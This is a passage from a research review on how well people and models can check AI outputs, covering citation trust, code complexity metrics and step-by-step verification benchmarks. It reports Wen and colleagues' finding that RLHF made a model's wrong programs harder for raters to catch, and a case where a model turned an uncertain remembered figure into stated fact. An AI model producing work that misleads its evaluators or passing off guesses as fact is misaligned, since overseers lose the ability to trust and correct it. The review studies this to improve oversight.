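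The effect of random citations is less clear. Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that even random citations raised trust. In their detailed results, however, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 versus 7.73).

In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that people did not trust chatbot answers with source icons significantly more than answers with nothing added. For *When Should I Trust This?*, they showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of an answer, with or without source icons or a statement of confidence. Participants rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. However, they could not open the sources from a screenshot, and icons may be less persuasive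 than citations attached to particular sentences.

The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Greater detail can also lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in an answer with evidence from research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. Citations probably raise trust a little in some settings even when readers don't check them, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

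### Citation scores as a proxy

The main advantage of citation scores is that they give a result for each sentence without relying on the mistakes of the readers being tested. The person or model judging whether the source supports a sentence can still be wrong, but has the source open and a narrow question to answer. Evaluators can also score thousands of sentences without planting any errors.

The scores aren't very useful for conclusions that a writer draws from cited facts. In the Harwick answer, the 120 days come from a division and don't appear on any page, so that sentence counts as unsupported under Liu and colleagues' rule. Wan and colleagues remove reasoning sentences before scoring, so that models don't lose points for conclusions that no source could contain. Removing the sentence would raise the answer's recall from 33% to 50%. Under either rule, the answer would get the same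 score if it gave 210 days instead of 120, so neither score shows how easily a reader could catch a mistake in the division.

Citation scores also ignore how many readers open the source. Suppose a claim is false and the cited page contradicts it. Let *o* be the share of readers who open the page, *d* the share of those readers who then flag the claim, and *g* the share of the other readers who flag it anyway. Then

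detection rate = *o* × *d* + (1 − *o*) × *g*.

If 10% of readers open the cited page, 90% of them notice the contradiction, and 5% of those who don't open it are suspicious anyway, the detection rate is 13.5%. If everyone opened the page, the rate would be 90% for the same sentence and citation. Making the contradiction so plain that everyone who opens the page notices it would add only one percentage point, while getting 20% of readers to open the page instead of 10% would add 8.5.

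## Code complexity and readability scores

Software can compute some scores from code alone. Wen and colleagues used two of them to explain why raters approved more wrong programs after RLHF. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small functions that the rest of the program calls) and higher cyclomatic complexity than wrong programs from the original model. Wen and colleagues infer that this made the programs harder to understand and evaluate. Their explanation assumes that complex code is harder to understand and that reviewers miss more errors in code they find hard to understand.

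### How the scores work

To count the independent paths through a piece of code, as Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, one draws the code as a graph, with a node for each block of statements that always run together and an edge for each way of getting from one block to the next. For a single function with *E* edges and *N* nodes,

cyclomatic complexity = *E* − *N* + 2.

In ordinary code, this equals the number of loops and conditions plus one. Take a function that lists the reservoirs with less than 30 days of water left:

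```python
def warnings(reservoirs, draw):
    out = []
    for r in reservoirs:
        if r.volume is not None:
            if draw > 0:
                if r.volume / draw < 30:
                    out.append(r.name)
    return out
```

Its graph has seven nodes (the first line, the loop, the three conditions, the line that adds a name, and the return) and ten edges, so its complexity is 10 − 7 + 2 = 5.

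The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as a measure of how hard code is to understand. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow of the code, plus another point for each level of nesting around that break. The loop above gets 1 point and the three conditions get 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10.

A programmer could move the conditions into a helper function without changing the results:

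```python
def is_low(r, draw):
    if r.volume is None:
        return False
    if draw <= 0:
        return False
    return r.volume / draw < 30

def warnings(reservoirs, draw):
    out = []
    for r in reservoirs:
        if is_low(r, draw):
            out.append(r.name)
    return out
```

| Version | Cyclomatic complexity of each function | Total | Cognitive complexity of each function | Total |
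|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Split | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

Splitting the function halves the total cognitive complexity but raises the total cyclomatic complexity, because each function's cyclomatic score starts at one. In an experiment described below, a short program that computes the areas of rectangles has a total cyclomatic complexity of 5, although it contains no loops or conditions, because its four functions and main part each count as one. If the score is averaged over functions instead, adding helper functions usually lowers it. If Wen and colleagues averaged this way, the two differences they found would partly be the same difference measured twice.

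The programs that Wen and colleagues use to illustrate unreadable code fit this pattern. The task is to decide whether a list of 1s and −1s can be rearranged so that a given stretch adds up to zero. The pre-RLHF program has a helper function, `check`, with a complexity of 4, and a main part with a complexity of 2. The mistake is in `check`, which uses only the two ends of the stretch. The post-RLHF program is a single block with a complexity of 8. It keeps a running total of the numbers in their original order and doesn't account for rearranging them. One of its conditions updates a counter that the program never uses.

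Readability scores come from people's ratings instead of a fixed rule. Buse and Weimer asked 121 computer science students to rate 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. Researchers use ratings like these to train a model that labels code as readable or unreadable based on features such as line length and number of blank lines (Scalabrino, 2018). The model predicts how readable people would find new code, which may differ from how well they would understand it.

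### Predicting how well people understand code

The largest test of cognitive complexity is a meta-analysis, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, which Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner published in 2020. They collected about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten earlier experiments. They averaged the results for each piece across its readers and compared the average with the code's cognitive complexity.

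| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how understandable it was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People took longer over complex code and found it harder, but they were only slightly less likely to answer questions about it correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for the difficulty by spending more time. If so, complexity may reduce accuracy more when time is short, as it usually was for the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The weak correlation between complexity and correct answers is therefore not strong evidence against their explanation.

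Earlier results were much less encouraging. Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 students and professional developers read Java methods, and tested 121 possible predictors of understanding, including cyclomatic complexity and the developers' experience. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one of the 121 had even a weak correlation with time (0.11), and the strongest correlation with ratings was −0.13. A reanalysis of the data found that combinations of features had a small but significant relationship with understanding.

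Averaging probably explains part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.54. Some people read code much faster than others, and averaging over readers removes most of that variation. If differences between pieces of code account for only 20% of the variation in individual reading times, a score that correlates at 0.54 with the average times would correlate at only about 0.54 × √0.2 = 0.24 with individual times. The score might help a developer choose which functions to simplify, but it would poorly predict how long a particular reviewer needs.

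Length may account for some of the remaining correlation. Longer code takes longer to read and usually contains more loops and conditions. Suppose that cognitive complexity has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with time. Among pieces of code of the same length, the correlation between complexity and time would be

(0.54 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.125.

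The 0.8 and 0.6 are invented, but a strong relationship between cognitive complexity and simpler measures is realistic. In *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures*, Lavazza (2021) found that a few traditional measures predict cognitive complexity fairly accurately, so cognitive complexity adds little information beyond them. A researcher who wants to show that complexity itself slows people down has to compare pieces of code of similar length.

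Lavazza and others later used such measures to predict how long people need to understand code. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reports that the average error of these predictions was about 30%. With that error, a function that takes ten minutes to understand might get a prediction of seven or thirteen minutes. This could be accurate enough to tell a two-minute function from a twenty-minute one, but not to rank functions that take similar times.

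### Predicting which of two pieces is easier

De Silva and colleagues tested ten kinds of model, from simple classifiers to GPT-5.4, on an easier task than predicting a score for each piece of code. The models predict which of two pieces people will find easier, or that the two are about equal. The study used Buse and Weimer's ratings and 50 of the methods from Scalabrino's experiment, a total of 150 pieces of code and about 12,500 human measurements.

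They compared each model with the better of two baselines. One always gives the most common answer, and the other guesses at random in proportion to how common each answer is. The relative improvement is

(model's score − baseline's score) / baseline's score.

Models that predicted a separate score for each piece of code often failed to beat the baselines, and their average improvement was at most 33.4%. When the models compared two pieces of code using results averaged over readers, they beat the baselines in 96.8% of configurations, with improvements of up to 159.8%. Predictions of an individual developer's judgment were less consistent.

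The gap between 33.4% and 159.8% exaggerates the advantage of comparing pairs. A baseline that scores *b* out of 1 can be improved on by at most (1 − *b*)/*b*. In one of the tasks with separate scores, 37 of the 50 methods belonged to the same class. Always guessing that class gives an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.63, so even a perfect model could improve on it by only 59%. The 96.8% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the baseline's score.

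Comparing pairs would be enough for many uses of local verifiability. For example, to find out whether a model's errors are concentrated in the parts that are hardest to check, a researcher needs to rank the parts, not score each one exactly. However, the models in this study learned to predict ratings and answers to questions about the code. Ranking functions by how readable they look could give a different order from ranking them by how often reviewers miss their bugs.

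In Scalabrino's experiment, developers often thought they understood code better than they did. They said they understood the method in 304 of 440 attempts, but in 227 of those 304 they got at least one of three questions about it wrong, and in 89 they got at least two wrong. A score that predicts how readable people find code would not measure this gap. The functions that reviewers wrongly think they understand may well be the ones where they overlook errors.

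### Equal scores, different mistakes

Small changes to a program can lead readers to make many more mistakes without affecting the program's complexity. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs. Each person saw one of two or three versions of each program, and the researchers graded the answers from 0 to 10.

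| Program and version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Average grade | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no blank lines | 3 | 2 | 8.8 | 67 seconds |
| Counting, two blank lines | 5 | 2 | 5.9 | 56 seconds |
| Filtering lists, with helper functions | 24 | 7 | 4.7 | 143 seconds |
| Filtering lists, without helper functions | 19 | 7 | 5.8 | 152 seconds |
| Rectangles, plain numbers | 18 | 2 | 9.7 | 77 seconds |
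| Rectangles, with a class | 21 | 5 | 9.4 | 73 seconds |
| Rectangles, with coordinate pairs | 14 | 2 | 9.5 | 80 seconds |

The counting program has a loop with two print statements, and both run every time the loop repeats. In one version, two blank lines separate the statements. Python ignores blank lines, but 59% of the answers for this version had the second statement running only once, after the loop ended, compared with 15% for the other version. Hansen and colleagues mention that people tend to find code with more blank lines more readable, so a readability score could be higher for the version that misled more people.

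The rectangle programs show that length and complexity can both mispredict how long people take to read code. The version with coordinate pairs was the shortest, and its complexity was no higher than the plain version's, but people took longer over it, probably because its many expressions such as `xy_2[0] - xy_1[0]` took effort to decode. The version with a class was the longest and had the highest complexity, but people were no slower on it.

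Helper functions did not clearly help either. Participants got lower grades on the list program when it used helper functions, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about reviewing, because the programs were tiny and more than half the participants had used Python for a year or less. Predicting a program's exact output also requires following every call to a helper function, whereas a reviewer could check the function once and then rely on it.

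### Understanding code and finding a fault in it

A reviewer can find a bug without understanding the program, for example by running a test that makes it crash, but even complete understanding doesn't guarantee that they will notice an error. Someone who understands every line of the reservoir function can't tell that the limit should have been 60 days unless they know the water board's rule, and changing 30 to 60 doesn't affect either complexity score. The planted bug `[[]] * n` from the experiment by McAleese and colleagues is an even clearer case, because it is subtle but contains no loop or condition.

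The meta-analysis provides little evidence about finding bugs, because people had to find one in only one of its ten experiments. That experiment used six pieces of code and recorded only the time taken. In the others, people mostly had to work out a program's output or answer questions about the program.

In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether reviewers miss more problems in complex code. They asked 216 developers with one to four years of experience to inspect 12 Java classes (units of code that usually contain several functions) and say whether each had a problem with its design, style or anything else. The researchers had agreed beforehand that ten of the classes had problems and two did not.

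The developers rated complex classes as harder to understand, with correlations of −0.38 for cyclomatic complexity and −0.33 for cognitive complexity. But they noticed problems more often in the complex classes:

| Classes | Cyclomatic complexity | Average share of developers who reported a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Five most complex, all with problems | 56 to 130 | 70% |
| Five others with problems | 2 to 37 | 45% |
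| Two without problems | 6 and 7 | 22% |

If complexity made problems harder to notice, we would expect the opposite result, but there are other possible explanations. The complex classes may have had more problems, or more obvious ones. For two of them, the researchers' list of problems included excessive cognitive complexity, so a developer who complained that the code was complicated was right by definition. Developers may also have assumed that any class they struggled with must have a problem.

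The experiment can't rule out that last explanation, because both classes without problems were simple. A developer who reported a problem in every complex class would have a detection rate of 100% on those classes, but their false alarm rate couldn't be calculated, because all of those classes had problems. Calculating a balanced score for complex code would require complex classes without problems. The reported precision of 97% is also less impressive than it looks, because ten of the 12 classes had problems. A developer who reported a problem in all 12 would have been right 83% of the time.

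Cyclomatic complexity is also a strange measure for whole classes. One of the 12 had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a cognitive complexity of zero, which implies that it was a long list of functions without loops or conditions. The researchers reported that many of its functions were unimplemented, a problem a reviewer could notice at a glance.

### Reviewing programs that a model wrote

Complexity may matter more when a model has written the code, because the reviewer hasn't had to work out how to write it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers who work without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it before they can change it. If a model makes the change and the code passes the project's automatic tests, the reviewer can accept it without understanding it. Spinellis argues this without measuring it, but it is consistent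 with the programs that Wen and colleagues studied, which often passed the raters' tests and were still wrong.

There is limited evidence that tangled code made raters rely on tests instead of reading, since they wrote only slightly more tests for programs the model wrote after RLHF. Those programs also passed simple tests more often and had fewer lines that would obviously crash. Either change could have raised the miss rate even if the code had stayed as readable.

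An imaginary example shows why comparing averages before and after RLHF can't separate these causes. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs from before RLHF and 100 from after. Raters miss 30% of the errors in the first group and 48% in the second, close to the actual rates, and complexity makes no difference within either group:

| Wrong programs | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Miss rate for both groups together |
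|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70 programs, 30% missed | 30 programs, 48% missed | 35% |
| Complex | 30 programs, 30% missed | 70 programs, 48% missed | 43% |

Both complexity and the miss rate rise after training. If we pool all 200 programs, raters seem to miss more errors in complex ones, although complexity has no effect in this example. A better analysis would compare simple and complex wrong programs from the same stage of training, ideally ones that attempt the same problem and pass the same simple tests.

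The cause of the programs' complexity is also in some doubt. Chandna and colleagues attribute part of the complexity to flaws they found in the training, but would be somewhat surprised if those flaws explained most of the effect on programs. Their criticism concerns whether ordinary RLHF would produce such code, not whether raters miss more errors in it.

Wen and colleagues' explanation is plausible, and it has the advantage that scores such as cyclomatic complexity don't depend on which errors raters missed. But they did not report whether raters missed more errors in more complex programs, or in the more complex functions within a program. The function-level comparison matters because a complex program's bug may be in a two-line helper function that is easy to check.

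Code makes a direct test fairly easy, because one can change its structure without changing what it does. An experimenter could write two versions of a wrong program, one nested and one split into helper functions, and run both on the same inputs to help confirm that they make the same mistakes. The experimenter would do the same with a corrected program, then show each reviewer one of the four versions and ask them to point to any faulty line. Since the two wrong versions would pass and fail the same tests, a difference in balanced scores between the nested and split programs would have to come from how the code is written.

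## Depth and position of a step in a chain of reasoning

A reader may be able to check one step of a written solution in seconds, but can't trust its result without also checking the earlier steps it depends on. Step depth, the number of those earlier steps, is a simple measure of how much checking that involves.

### What depth can mean

People also use "depth" to mean a step's position in the text, the length of the longest chain of dependencies behind it, or the number of premises a reader has to recall to check it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it.

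Suppose someone asks how many days Harwick will be without water if no rain falls after 1 March, and gets this solution:

| Position | Step | Premises | Longest chain | Step depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reservoir holds 4.2 million cubic metres. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Homes use 20,000 cubic metres a day. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Farms use 5,000. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Factories use 10,000. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
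| 5 | Together they use 35,000. | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | The water will last 120 days. | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | It will run out on 29 June. | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | A new pipeline opens on 1 August. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | The town will have no water for 33 days. | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The pipeline's opening date comes second to last but depends on nothing before it. The total of 35,000 has the most premises, all of them within three lines. The date of 29 June has only one premise, the 120 days, but a mistake in any of six earlier steps could make it wrong.

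All these numbers depend on how the solution is divided into steps. If the solution gave the three uses and their total in a single step, the last step's depth would fall from eight to five, although the reader would have just as much to check.

Identifying premises takes judgement too, but models do it fairly well. Mukherjee and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview to label the premises in solutions to maths problems. They inspected 71 of the solutions and found discrepancies in 4. Several other models found about 90% or more of the labelled premises. These models did worse when the researchers asked about one pair of steps at a time, because they often counted an indirect dependency as a premise.

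### How small risks add up

If a rater judges each step correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of judging all *n* steps correctly is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is about 36%.

This is why a step can be easy to check but hard to trust. Anyone with a calendar can confirm that there are 33 days from 29 June to 1 August, so a rater might have a 95% chance of judging that step correctly given its premises. But the step depends on eight others, and if each has the same chance, the chance of judging all nine correctly is 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63%. The chance for the pipeline's opening date is 95% because it doesn't depend on any earlier steps.

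Suppose one of the 20 steps is wrong, and the rater has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5% on every step. The rater will flag at least one step 98% of the time, so the 36% is not a detection rate. Flagging the right step is harder. If the rater stops at the first step that looks wrong, that step will be the actual error 95% of the time when the error is in step 1, 60% when it is in step 10 and 36% when it is in step 20. Late errors are harder to locate in this example even though every step is equally easy to check. If all 20 steps are right, the rater will still reject the solution 64% of the time.

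### One solution in four layouts

A reader of plain text has to work out which steps depend on which. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different layout helps people find a faulty step. They used four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each wrong solution contained one planted error from nine possible types, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit, a missing step or an invented fact.

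The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose average times were suspiciously short or long. Each of the remaining 125 students saw ten solutions in a single layout, one with each type of error and one without any. They had no time limit. They judged whether each solution was right and, if not, said which step was wrong.

The first layout was plain text. The second highlighted the key quantities and showed one step at a time. The third showed the solution as lines of pseudo-code, and the fourth showed it as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as the lines connecting them.

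| Layout | Right verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with any of the three interactive layouts were significantly better than students with plain text at reaching the right verdict and at finding the wrong step. No two layouts differed significantly in how long students took.

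All three interactive layouts had a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity, so students' results with the graph may not be due only to its visible dependencies. Students with the highlighted text had the same aids without a graph and did nearly as well. Only the graph's lead of about six points over that layout might come from showing dependencies, and students' verdicts did not differ significantly between the two layouts.

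The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine solutions were wrong for every right one. A student who called every solution wrong would score 90%, which is better than the average for any layout. An interactive layout might therefore have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Each layout had only about 30 verdicts on right solutions, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. Identifying the wrong step is a better measure, because a random guess among four to seven steps succeeds only 14% to 25% of the time.

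The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. It gives the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for verdicts, for identifying the wrong step and for time. Three different measures would hardly ever produce the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. One of the pairwise comparisons has a *U* of 300.8, which is impossible because *U* must be a whole number or end in .5. The 19-point gap between the graph and plain text is probably real, since it is large and has its own pairwise test, but the exact significance levels are unreliable.

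Zhou and colleagues don't report results by the position or depth of the wrong step, and either could make little difference in solutions of four to seven steps.

Graphs also get harder to read as reasoning gets longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the dependencies in reasoning that can run to a hundred steps or more. It puts a red outline around any step that depends on a suspected error, even if the step itself looks correct. Sixteen people tried the tool and were interviewed about it. They mostly liked it, but one complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Nobody used plain text for comparison, so the interviews can't show whether the tool helps people find more errors.

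One case shows how a doubt can be hidden deep in a chain of reasoning. A model trying to work out a baseball player's statistics gave a figure from memory and said it wasn't sure. Later steps repeated the figure as fact, although the model had not looked anything up in between. Someone who read only the end of the reasoning would have had no reason to suspect the figure.

### Where annotators stop

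Researchers need to know which steps are wrong to measure how well raters judge them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels for the PRM800K dataset. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and people labelled each step as positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong or unreasonable). The labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution to compare with.

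For about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare step-by-step labelling with a single verdict on the whole solution. Stopping early kept the effort similar, because a rater who can't look up the answer has to find the first mistake anyway to judge a solution wrong. They also mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that their reward model rated highly, so the errors were harder than average to spot, at least for that model. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

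*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. At least three people without special expertise labelled each solution in four of the five tasks, and software labelled most of the fifth. These labellers agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.98 or higher, where 1 is perfect), but the researchers deliberately chose tasks with unambiguous mistakes.

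In one of the word-sorting solutions, the fourth step drops the word "hypochlorite" from the list, so the annotators mark that step as the first mistake and stop. The fifth step puts the word back and gives the right answer, but the annotators don't label it.

Stopping at the first error also distorts any comparison of early and late steps. If every step has the same chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that the first error is in step *k* is

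(1 − *e*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *e*,

as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out. With *e* at 10%, this gives 10% for step 1 and 3.9% for step 10. Labelled errors would then cluster near the start even though late steps go wrong just as often. Only 39% of solutions would get a label for step 10 at all, and in every one of those the first nine steps would be right. A rater tested on these labels would never have to judge a late step that follows a mistake, which is exactly the situation where depth should matter most.

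### What counts as wrong after a mistake

Annotators stop at the first error partly because it is unclear how to label the steps after it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the earliest error for this reason. It gives the example of a step that finds *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number.

Other researchers label every step, so they need a rule for steps that follow a mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, because a competition proof has to be entirely correct to get full marks. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps with a wrong premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, is more lenient. A step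 that only restates an earlier mistake can count as correct, but one that uses the mistake to reach a further conclusion is wrong.

Suppose step 5 of the Harwick solution gives the total as 40,000 instead of 35,000, and there are no other mistakes. The water then lasts 105 days and runs out on 14 June, and the town has no water for 48 days. The rules lead to different labels:

| Rule | 5: total | 6: days | 7: date | 8: pipeline | 9: days without water |
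|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman, Tyen, Zheng and their colleagues | Wrong | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Pandit and colleagues | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Native error | Accumulation error | Accumulation error | Right | Accumulation error |

Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, a rater who overlooks the bad addition but correctly confirms the later arithmetic gets four misses for one oversight. The rule makes sense for grading proofs, but it would make deep steps look harder to check than they are. Measuring local verifiability requires the distinction that Mukherjee and colleagues draw. Researchers can then measure how well raters judge a step given its premises, and use the dependencies between steps to work out how far to trust that step.

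### What the benchmarks show about checking steps

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level maths looked for the first error in each one. Three experts started on every solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. Agreement fell as the problems got harder:

| Source of the problems | First three experts agreed, solutions with an error | First three experts agreed, correct solutions |
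|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These are some of the best figures on how reliably experts judge steps, but they understate the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, and the table leaves those out. They also gave the experts reference solutions, because without them the experts hesitated when unsure of the right approach. The remaining solutions are those whose errors experts can agree on, so a rater's score on this benchmark probably overestimates how well the rater would do on all solutions.

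The harder problems also had longer solutions, with an average of 8.6 steps for Omni-MATH solutions with errors and 5.3 for GSM8K. The table can't show whether experts disagreed because there were more steps or because each step was harder.

A solution can contain wrong steps and still reach the correct final answer, so a reader who checks only the answer would miss those errors. Among model-written solutions with correct answers, experts found an error in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages would probably be lower today.

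Hard2Verify covers 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, with a label for each of the 1,860 steps. Labelling took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including reviews. GPT-5 was the best of 29 models at checking the steps, with a balanced score of 86.5%, while weaker models accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 scored only 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step.

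Several projects from 2026 continue this work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* rewrites a proof as separate blocks that a model can check one at a time, and tests this method on Hard2Verify. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* collects 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. A model that read each proof as a whole found the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. *AdvancedMathBench*, from July, reports that leading models still missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and that the best models at writing proofs weren't always the best at checking them.

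### Does detection depend on position?

The most direct test of position used models as raters. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K, with a median length of 13 steps, in which people had approved every step. They had a model replace one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical one, then gave three other models two tests. In one, the model was given the solution up to the replaced step and judged only that step. In the other, it was given the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests with the original steps to measure false alarms.

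| Model | One step: detection rate | One step: false alarm rate | Whole solution: reported an error | Whole solution: false alarm rate | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

For o4-mini, these rates give a balanced score of 91% on single steps and 77% on whole solutions. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison shows how much harder it can be to judge a step when the rater doesn't know where to look.

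The results also show that multiplying probabilities can exaggerate how fast false alarms build up. With a false alarm rate of 10.4% per step, independent checks of 13 steps would produce at least one false alarm 76% of the time. The actual figure for o4-mini was 40%, so the model evidently didn't treat the solution as 13 separate checks. Tyen and colleagues did find that models wrongly rejected more flawless solutions when they had to give a verdict on every step, which fits the general idea that more checks produce more false alarms.

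All three models tended to place the error too early, by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 steps. Mittal and Arike suspect that the models settled on the first step that looked suspicious. But on single steps, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more errors late in the solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well throughout. A late step has more text before it, so an error there may contradict more of what the model has just read.

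A step's content seems to have mattered more than its position. The errors o4-mini caught were in steps with many mathematical symbols, while the ones it missed were more often in steps written in ordinary words. If late steps in a solution contain more formulas, that alone could explain why models judged them more accurately.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often an error in a model's reasoning carried through to the answer. This happened for 33.5% of early errors and 22.5% of late ones, but the early errors also had more steps after them. Among errors with three or four steps remaining, the rates were 29.4% for early errors and 30.6% for late ones. This comparison doesn't isolate position either, because the late group contained more problems from a harder set.

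Mukherjee and colleagues had models check each step of a solution using only that step's premises instead of everything before it. On wrong solutions to grade-school problems, this raised the share of native errors (mistakes in the step itself) that Llama 3.1 70B recognised from 61% to 75%, but lowered its accuracy on correct steps from 97% to 89%, so the average of the two rose by only about three points. Recognition of accumulation errors (valid steps that rely on an earlier mistake) rose much more, from 12% to 58%, mostly because software traced the dependencies between steps and marked every step that had a wrong premise. When the model was given the full text, it usually failed to connect a valid step to the earlier mistake.

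None of this measures how depth affects people. An experimenter could separate depth from position by changing one while keeping the other fixed for the same step. In the Harwick solution, moving the pipeline's opening date from line 8 to line 1 changes its position but not its depth. To change only depth, the experimenter could state in the question that the town uses 35,000 cubic metres a day and replace steps 2 to 5 with four irrelevant facts. The calculation of the 120 days would stay in line 6, but its depth would fall from five to one. If raters caught a planted error in that calculation equally often in both versions, depth wouldn't matter for judging the step, although it would still matter for trusting the result.

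### Steps that are missing

Labeling every step in a chain of reasoning can't record a step that is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on reasoning about images and found that both had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented fact. When a model checked each of a set of examples five times, it caught every contradiction all five times, but only 42% of the omissions at least once.

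Mittal and Arike found the same weakness in maths. They removed up to 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions and asked models to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70% removed, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing.

Step depth is also a flawed proxy for how easy a step is to check, because leaving out steps lowers it. If the Harwick solution skipped steps 2 to 5 and just divided by 35,000, the depth of the step that gives 120 days would fall to one. That step would look easier to check, but the reader couldn't tell where the 35,000 came from.

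### Steps that a computer checks

Software can check steps without becoming less reliable as the chain gets longer, but each step must be in a formal language. ReasonDiag uses a language model to translate each step from ordinary prose into logical formulas, which a program called a solver then tests. It also looks up factual claims on the web. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 long pieces of reasoning in which people had labelled the errors. The system found 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Some of the false alarms arose because the solver rejects any step that relies on something unstated, as steps in ordinary prose often do.

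Mathematicians avoid this by writing the whole proof in a formal language. The most popular is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the person or model that wrote it is reliable (Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). This reduces the need for mathematicians to check the same work by hand repeatedly (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

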